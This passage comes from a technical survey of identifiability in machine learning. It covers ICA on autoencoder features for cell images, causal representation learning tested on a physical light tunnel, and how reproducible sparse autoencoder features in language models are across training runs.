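| PLK1 | 6 | 0.803 | 0.811 | 0.815 | 0.792 |
| SRC | 1 | 0.660 | 0.694 | 0.706 | 0.676 |

ICA gave the best result for every gene. The random rotation contains exactly the same information as the ICA features, so ICA's advantage of 0.023 to 0.043 over it must come from the choice of axes. The axes matter here because a decision tree usually splits on one feature at a time. A linear head could compensate for any rotation, so it might not benefit from ICA's choice of axes.

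The classifiers also relied on fewer features after ICA. Nelson and colleagues measured how unevenly the trees distributed their splits across features, on a scale from 0 (all features used equally) to 1 (only one feature used). For HCK, this score rose from 0.156 with the unchanged features to 0.241 with ICA, though the splits were still spread widely.

To see where the predictive information was, they compared the most important quarter of the features with the rest:

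concentration = AUROC of the top quarter / AUROC of the rest − 1.

The concentration was 0.163 for the unchanged features, 0.332 after whitening and 0.386 after ICA. It was 0.287 after whitening and a random rotation, so more than half of the increase from 0.163 to 0.386 didn't depend on ICA's axes. Any axes should show some concentration, since the top features are the ones that proved most useful for the prediction.

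These results are good evidence that ICA lets this kind of classifier depend more on a small set of features and work better on new plates. They don't show that those features encode biology or that the others encode technical differences. Nobody knows the true factors behind these images. A more direct test would be whether the less important features predict the plate better than the top quarter. The study also applied ICA to only one trained autoencoder, so it doesn't show that another training run would yield the same features.

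The theorem about recovering true factors with ICA does not guarantee recovery here. It requires perfect reconstruction, which a masked autoencoder cannot achieve when the hidden part of an image is uncertain. It also requires independent factors, but the plate and the gene alteration were not independent in these data because some plates contained only controls.

### A physical system with known factors

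In *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025) tested identifiable methods on real measurements with known factors. They used a light tunnel, an apparatus described in *The Causal Chambers* (2024). A lamp at one end has adjustable red, green and blue brightness. Its light passes through two rotating polarisers to a camera, and sensors along the way measure its intensity. The experimenters set all five factors, which are the three brightness levels and the two polariser angles.

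The mixing function is simple by the field's standards. A small neural network can closely imitate the camera images, and an ordinary supervised network can recover all five settings from a real image. The images therefore contain enough information to recover the factors, so a method that fails to recover them has failed to separate them.

Gamella and colleagues tested one method from each of three families, and none recovered the factors consistently. The first, contrastive causal representation learning, uses data from before and after interventions on each factor. They trained it on 60,000 images that met its assumptions about how the factors cause one another. Its MCC with the true factors was only 0.285, and five training runs produced very different causal graphs. On images from a noise-free simulator with the same settings, its MCC was 0.891.

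They attribute the difference to noise. The lamp flickers 2,000 times a second, the sensors add errors, and the polariser angles change the relative strength of both. But the method assumes that each setting of the factors always produces the same image. This explanation is plausible, though the simulated images may differ from the real ones in other ways. Adding realistic noise to the simulator would test the explanation more directly.

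The second method uses several views that share some factors, such as an image and a set of sensor readings. It recovered shared factors better than unshared ones but could not separate the two polariser angles, even though one view included a sensor reading that tracked the second angle almost perfectly. The third method learns from time series with interventions. The second and third methods also failed on the simulated data, so noise cannot fully explain their failures.

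Poor implementation could have contributed. Gamella and colleagues found that details like network architecture and data preparation drastically affected some methods, and that public, well-tested code was often missing. To guard against mistakes, they used the original code where possible and first ran each method on artificial data like those in its original paper. The developers of two methods also helped them. A scientist with a new data set would probably face the same difficulties without the developers' help.

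The experiment tests assumptions about the mixing function but not about natural causal structure, because the experimenters chose how the factors depend on one another. Success in the tunnel would also not guarantee success elsewhere, but researchers have little reason to trust a method on brain recordings or tissue scans if it fails on such a simple system.

The methods tested did not include xCEBRA or the combination of an autoencoder and ICA. xCEBRA's theorem also assumes mixing without noise. Schneider and colleagues still obtained excellent results when they added Gaussian noise to their simulated neurons, but the noise in the light tunnel is not simply added to the signal. A useful test would be to run xCEBRA on the tunnel's data, treating some settings as measured and others as unknown.

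### The case for a more empirical theory

Reizinger and colleagues argue in a position paper that identifiability theory needs to start from what researchers observe in practice. Most theorems assume unlimited data and perfectly completed training, and they don't explain the effects of batch size, initial weights or the choice of optimiser, or why some networks fail to learn certain factors. The proposed extension, Singular Identifiability Theory, is so far a research programme without theorems of its own.

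Reizinger and colleagues' main example is the contrastive method SimCLR. Engineers developed it without identifiability theory, and Zimmermann and colleagues then analysed a simplified version in which altering an image changes all its factors equally. Later work allowed some factors to change more than others, but still couldn't explain why trained networks lose some factors. Reizinger and colleagues take this to show that researchers should use theory and experiment to correct each other. They want theorists to model the image alterations that engineers use in practice, and experimenters to separate the effect of more data from that of more varied data.

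They also defend the theory's practical value by listing applications in neuroscience, genomics, climate science and other fields. The list shows that scientists find the methods useful, but not that the theorems' conditions held in those applications. The light tunnel results support the call for more empirical work. They also suggest making measurement noise a priority, since it is the suspected cause of the first method's failure and is missing from the position paper's table of gaps between theory and practice.

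## Sparse autoencoder features in language models

A single number in a language model's activations often responds to several unrelated things, so it is a poor explanation of the model's answer. Many researchers instead use the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), some of which are easy to describe, such as "adverbs that express frequency". But a second SAE trained on the same activations may learn different features.

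### How an SAE turns activations into features

Let z be the activations at one layer for one token. The encoder of the SAE computes an activity for each of K features,

a = σ(Wz + b),

where K is usually much larger than the number of activations and σ sets most activities to zero. The decoder gives each feature a fixed direction dᵢ and adds up the directions in proportion to the activities:

ẑ = a₁d₁ + … + a_K d_K + b′.

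The directions together form the dictionary D, and the activities form the code for that token. In a standard SAE, σ is a ReLU, and training minimises the average of

‖z − ẑ‖² + λ(a₁ + … + a_K).

The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises activity. The directions have length one, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking the activities and lengthening the directions. TopK SAEs keep the k largest activities and set the rest to zero, instead of penalising activity. For example, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) turned 768 activations of GPT-2 into 16,384 features, with 64 active for each token.

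Generalizing a claim about an SAE feature beyond one model and one SAE requires two identifiability results. Equally good language models must have matching activations, and equally good SAEs must find matching directions in those activations. Linear identifiability helps with the first requirement for last-layer activations, but researchers often train SAEs on middle layers.

If the activations of two models are linearly related, so that z′ = Az, a dictionary that reconstructs z exactly can be converted into one that reconstructs z′ exactly. If z = Da, then z′ = (AD)a, with the same features active. But real SAEs leave some error, and A changes which errors are large, so an SAE trained on z′ could still learn different features. The experiments below all keep the language model fixed, so they test only whether the dictionary and the codes are reproducible.

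### When a sparse dictionary is unique

Suppose a dictionary contains the directions d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.71, 0.71). The activation vector (2, 1) equals 2d₁ + d₂, but it also equals d₁ + 1.41d₃. Both codes use two features, so even someone who knows the dictionary cannot tell whether d₂ or d₃ is active. A penalty on total activity favours the code with d₃, whose activities sum to 2.41 instead of 3, but TopK with k = 2 allows either code.

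The classical condition that rules this out concerns the spark of the dictionary, which is the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent. If the spark is greater than 2k, no activation vector has two codes with at most k active features each:

1. Suppose that Da = Da′, so D(a − a′) = 0.
2. The difference a − a′ has at most 2k non-zero entries.
3. Any 2k directions are linearly independent, so all these entries must be zero and a = a′.

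The three directions in the example have a spark of 3, which guarantees unique codes with one active feature but not with two.

An SAE also has to learn the dictionary. Squires and Ravikumar use the intersection recipe to rederive a classical result for this case. If the dictionary's spark is greater than 2k, every combination of k features can occur, and their activities vary freely, then unlimited noise-free data determine the directions up to order and scale. They note that the usual class of SAE models lacks this guarantee because it doesn't restrict the spark.

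Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, adapt a theorem for finite data, in which a suitable set of k · C(K, k)² codes is enough, where C(K, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from K. For 16,384 features with 64 active, the formula gives about 10³⁶³ codes, more than any data set could contain. Fewer may be enough in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

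Song and colleagues argue that training a TopK SAE encourages the conditions of the theorem. The design enforces sparsity, the loss rewards accurate reconstruction, and an encoder that recovers every sparse code from its reconstruction implies a large enough spark. But only the sparsity is certain. A trained SAE may break the other conditions in several ways:

- It reconstructs the activations imperfectly. The GPT-2 SAEs of Gerasimov and colleagues explained about 89% of the variance.
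- Some directions may be nearly dependent, in which case small reconstruction errors can change the code a lot.
- Some combinations of features never occur in text.
- Training may end in one of many local optima.

The activations may also not be sparse sums of single directions. In their survey, Shi and colleagues cite circular representations of days and months, each of which takes up two dimensions.

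An SAE can reconstruct its input perfectly with the wrong features. Shi and colleagues describe one way this can happen, called absorption, which Chanin and colleagues analysed. Suppose one true feature is active for words that start with S and another for the word "short". A faithful SAE activates both features on "short". Another SAE could merge the two directions into a single feature for "short" and leave the S feature inactive on that word. The reconstruction is the same, but the sparsity penalty is lower. Chanin and colleagues found such a case in the language model Gemma-2-2B. Since absorption lowers the loss, every training run could make the same mistake, so agreement between runs would not show that the features are the true ones.

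### How many features reappear under another seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 features on one layer of Pythia-160M. The SAEs were trained on the same data in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose paired the features of the two SAEs one-to-one to maximize average cosine similarity, once using encoder directions and once using decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each case. This threshold is lenient, since it allows an angle of about 45 degrees between paired directions.

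The SAEs shared only 42% of their features. SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Training more SAEs increased the proportion of matched features only slowly. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the features in one still had no match in any of the other eight. Overlap fell with larger dictionaries and more active features, and rose with longer training.

Features without a close match in another run were often easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description predicted its activity well, but its similarity to its closest counterpart was only about 0.1. A convincing description is therefore little evidence that another run would find the same feature.

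Agreement is much higher in other settings. Shi and colleagues report that Leask and colleagues found a counterpart for 94% of features between two dictionaries of only 3,072 features. Song and colleagues argue that high agreement is achievable, and that researchers should report agreement as a standard criterion for judging SAEs. Consistent features would let others replicate findings and reuse the labels worked out for one SAE. They would also make it easier to trust features from private data, which outsiders cannot check.

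As a measure, Song and colleagues propose a version of the MCC that compares directions instead of feature values. For directions of length one, it is

(1/K) max Σ |dᵢ · d′_π(i)|,

where the maximum is over all one-to-one pairings π. TopK SAEs reached 0.80 on language model activations. An average of 0.80 could mean that most features match closely and a few not at all, or that every feature is off by 37 degrees. Paulo and Belrose found a cluster of close matches and another of poor ones, which makes the first reading more likely. The absolute value also counts opposite directions as a match, although they mean different things in an SAE whose activities cannot be negative.

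On artificial data with known directions, TopK SAEs recovered those directions with a score of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for standard SAEs. Agreement between runs followed the same trend, so Song and colleagues consider it a good substitute for this score when the true directions are unknown. But the data had only 16 directions in eight dimensions, where random directions would already score about 0.6. The TopK SAEs also had the correct dictionary size and number of active features, which nobody knows for a real language model. On real activations, however, Paulo and Belrose found standard SAEs more consistent than TopK SAEs.

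### Changing the SAE to make it identifiable

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, point out that matching dictionaries are not enough, because the codes can still differ. By their definition, an SAE is nearly identifiable if independent runs on unlimited data satisfy

‖a(z) − Πa′(z)‖ ≤ ε_a and ‖D − D′Πᵀ‖ ≤ ε_D,

where Π is one signed permutation that matches both the codes and the dictionaries. They prove that some dictionaries allow two equally accurate encoders that activate different features. Their proof uses the same kind of ambiguity as the three directions in a plane, with all the directions squeezed into a k-dimensional space. It shows that a stable dictionary doesn't guarantee stable codes, but real dictionaries are unlikely to be so degenerate.

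They identify three causes of instability and propose a change for each:

- **Opposite directions.** Activities in most SAEs cannot be negative, so a dictionary often contains both a direction and its near opposite. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello keep the k activities that are largest in absolute value, which lets one feature cover both.
- **Overlapping directions.** Directions that are active together may be nearly dependent. A penalty pushes them towards right angles.
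- **A weak encoder.** One matrix followed by TopK may be too simple to find the best code. A new encoder refines its answer in five steps.

The penalty is based on the restricted isometry property, which requires

(1 − δ)‖a‖² ≤ ‖Da‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖a‖².

Checking this for every possible combination of features is infeasible, so they require it only for combinations that come from pairs of observed codes. For a known dictionary, it is easy to see why this helps. If codes a and a′ both reconstruct z to within a distance ε, then ‖D(a − a′)‖ is at most 2ε, and therefore

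‖a − a′‖ ≤ 2ε/√(1 − δ).

Their main theorem extends the idea to learned dictionaries. If the features occur in varied enough combinations, both the codes and the dictionaries must agree more and more closely as the reconstruction error goes to zero. While formalising the proof in the proof checker Lean, the researchers found that one of their assumptions about variety was too weak and replaced it with a stronger one.

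The remaining assumptions are hard to satisfy. For any feature, some pair of codes must have only that feature in common. If a feature for "short" always occurs together with one for words starting with S, no two codes can share only the "short" feature. Real SAEs also have large errors. On Pythia-160M, the average squared error was about 0.17 for activation vectors of length one. At that error, even the simple bound above allows two codes to differ by 0.8 or more.

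The next table gives results for artificial data and for Pythia-160M, with 4,096 features and 40 active at a time. Dictionary similarity is the measure of Song and colleagues. Code overlap is the number of features active in both runs divided by the number active in either. Each row adds one change to the row above it.

| Version | Dictionary similarity, artificial | Code overlap, artificial | Dictionary similarity, Pythia | Code overlap, Pythia | Squared error, Pythia |
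|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.166 |
| Negative activities allowed | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.177 |
| Penalty on overlap | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.179 |
| Five-step encoder | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.148 |

On artificial data, the full method is almost perfectly reproducible. On Pythia, allowing negative activities accounts for all the improvement in these two scores. The five-step encoder gives the most accurate reconstruction, but it has slightly lower dictionary similarity and code overlap than ordinary TopK. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello suspect that the training process, rather than the encoder's design, is now the main obstacle. On activations from the image model DINOv2, the penalty did raise code overlap, from 0.52 to 0.59.

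Analysts should check codes as well as directions, because an explanation of a particular answer usually starts from the features that were active. In the TopK row for Pythia, dictionary similarity is high at 0.81, but code overlap is 0.40, which means that two runs share only about 23 of the 40 active features.

### Stable features and reproducible subspaces

Gerasimov and colleagues measured the stability of each feature separately. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 with different seeds and the same data, and chose one SAE as the anchor. For each of its features, they estimated the probability of reappearance as

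p̂ᵢ = (number of other SAEs with a direction whose cosine similarity to dᵢ is at least 0.7) / 95.

A feature counts as stable if p̂ᵢ is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. About half of the features were stable and a tenth were unstable. The type of SAE made a large difference, as the table shows. JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate activity threshold for each feature.

| Type of SAE | Active features | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
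|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (ReLU with penalty) | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

Standard SAEs were the most stable, as Paulo and Belrose had found, but reconstructed the activations less accurately. Among TopK SAEs, those with more active features were less stable, which fits the classical requirement that the spark exceed 2k. With training on up to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8%.

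Gerasimov and colleagues tested which features matter by removing random sets of them from the reconstruction and feeding the result back into GPT-2. They removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones, because unstable features are active less often and less strongly. Removing the unstable features still changed the reconstruction only slightly and the next-token prediction loss only modestly, while removing far fewer stable features did much more damage. Stable features therefore carry most of the signal that GPT-2 uses for its predictions. These results are averages over many tokens, so a rare unstable feature could still be decisive for a particular answer.

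Stable and unstable features also respond to different things. Automatically generated descriptions of unstable features mentioned a substring in 39% of cases, compared with 11% for stable features, whose descriptions more often mentioned phrases. As a control, Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Few of those features were stable, yet many scored high on interpretability.

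The directions of unstable features occupy fewer dimensions than those of an equal number of stable features, and the subspace that best captures the unstable features in one run also captures those in other runs well. Unstable features are therefore not simply noise, and different runs may represent the same region of activation space with different sets of directions.

Gerasimov and colleagues showed how this can happen with an artificial example. They created 100 directions in a 32-dimensional space, 80 of them generic and the other 20 all in one plane, and made each data point the sum of eight directions. TopK SAEs found the generic directions in almost every run, but a feature in the plane reappeared with a probability of only about 0.25. The subspace of the learned features was still much more similar between runs than expected by chance. Any three directions in a plane are linearly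 dependent, so this dictionary has a spark of at most 3 and the classical theorem doesn't apply.

Gerasimov and colleagues partly recovered the individual directions in the plane by clustering what the SAE had failed to reconstruct, although they had to know how many directions there were. The data therefore contained some information about these directions, so part of the instability comes from the SAE rather than from a limit on what the data can determine.

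The evidence for a shared subspace is weaker in real models. The unstable features in GPT-2 had an effective rank of about 65% of the 768 dimensions, compared with 81% for stable features. A subspace of about 500 dimensions is too large to explain an answer. Gerasimov and colleagues also acknowledge that other mechanisms may cause some of the instability.

### What "this feature caused the answer" can claim

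Showing that a prediction relies on a feature first requires intervening on that feature, since Guo and colleagues showed that a feature's association with an answer can differ greatly from its effect. How far the claim extends then depends on the results of other runs.

An analyst can name a feature if nearly every SAE trained on the same activations contains a similar direction that is active on the same inputs and has a similar effect when edited. Retraining many SAEs takes a lot of compute, but a check that needs less may be possible. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) predicts which features will reappear from six statistics of a single run, with an AUROC of 0.869. Such predictions could help an analyst choose features to study, but an important claim still needs a second run.

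If different SAEs recover the same small subspace but not the same individual feature, the claim should be about the subspace. Suppose the model's preference for an answer equals the first coordinate in some plane, and the activations in that plane are (2, 0). One SAE has the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), so removing its first feature lowers the preference by 2. Another has (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Both of its features are active, and removing either one lowers the preference by 1. Removing the whole plane lowers the preference by 2 in both cases. This is the same edit because both SAEs are applied to the same activations, so analysts using either SAE can agree on its effect.

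In all other cases, the claim should be limited to a specific run, as in "In this SAE, removing feature 3 made the answer less likely." Even a feature that every SAE finds has so far been shown in only one language model. Extending the claim to a retrained model requires evidence that the two models' activations match too.

Someone who works with only one model may reply that it doesn't matter whether another SAE would have found the same direction, because adding that direction to the activations has the same effect either way. Paulo and Belrose likewise recommend treating SAE features as a useful way to divide up the activations, without assuming that they are the features the model truly uses. An engineer can save an unstable direction, test it on new prompts, and use it to steer or monitor the model.

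The absorption example supports this reply. When Chanin and colleagues removed the feature for "short" in Gemma-2-2B, the model's score for the correct first letter, relative to the other letters, fell by more than 6. No other feature had an effect larger than 0.5. In that dictionary, the feature could be used to influence spelling, even though its label suggested a word and not a letter. In a dictionary without absorption, removing the feature for "short" might have had little effect on the first letter. An engineer who replaces the SAE or fine-tunes the model would therefore have to test the feature's effect again.
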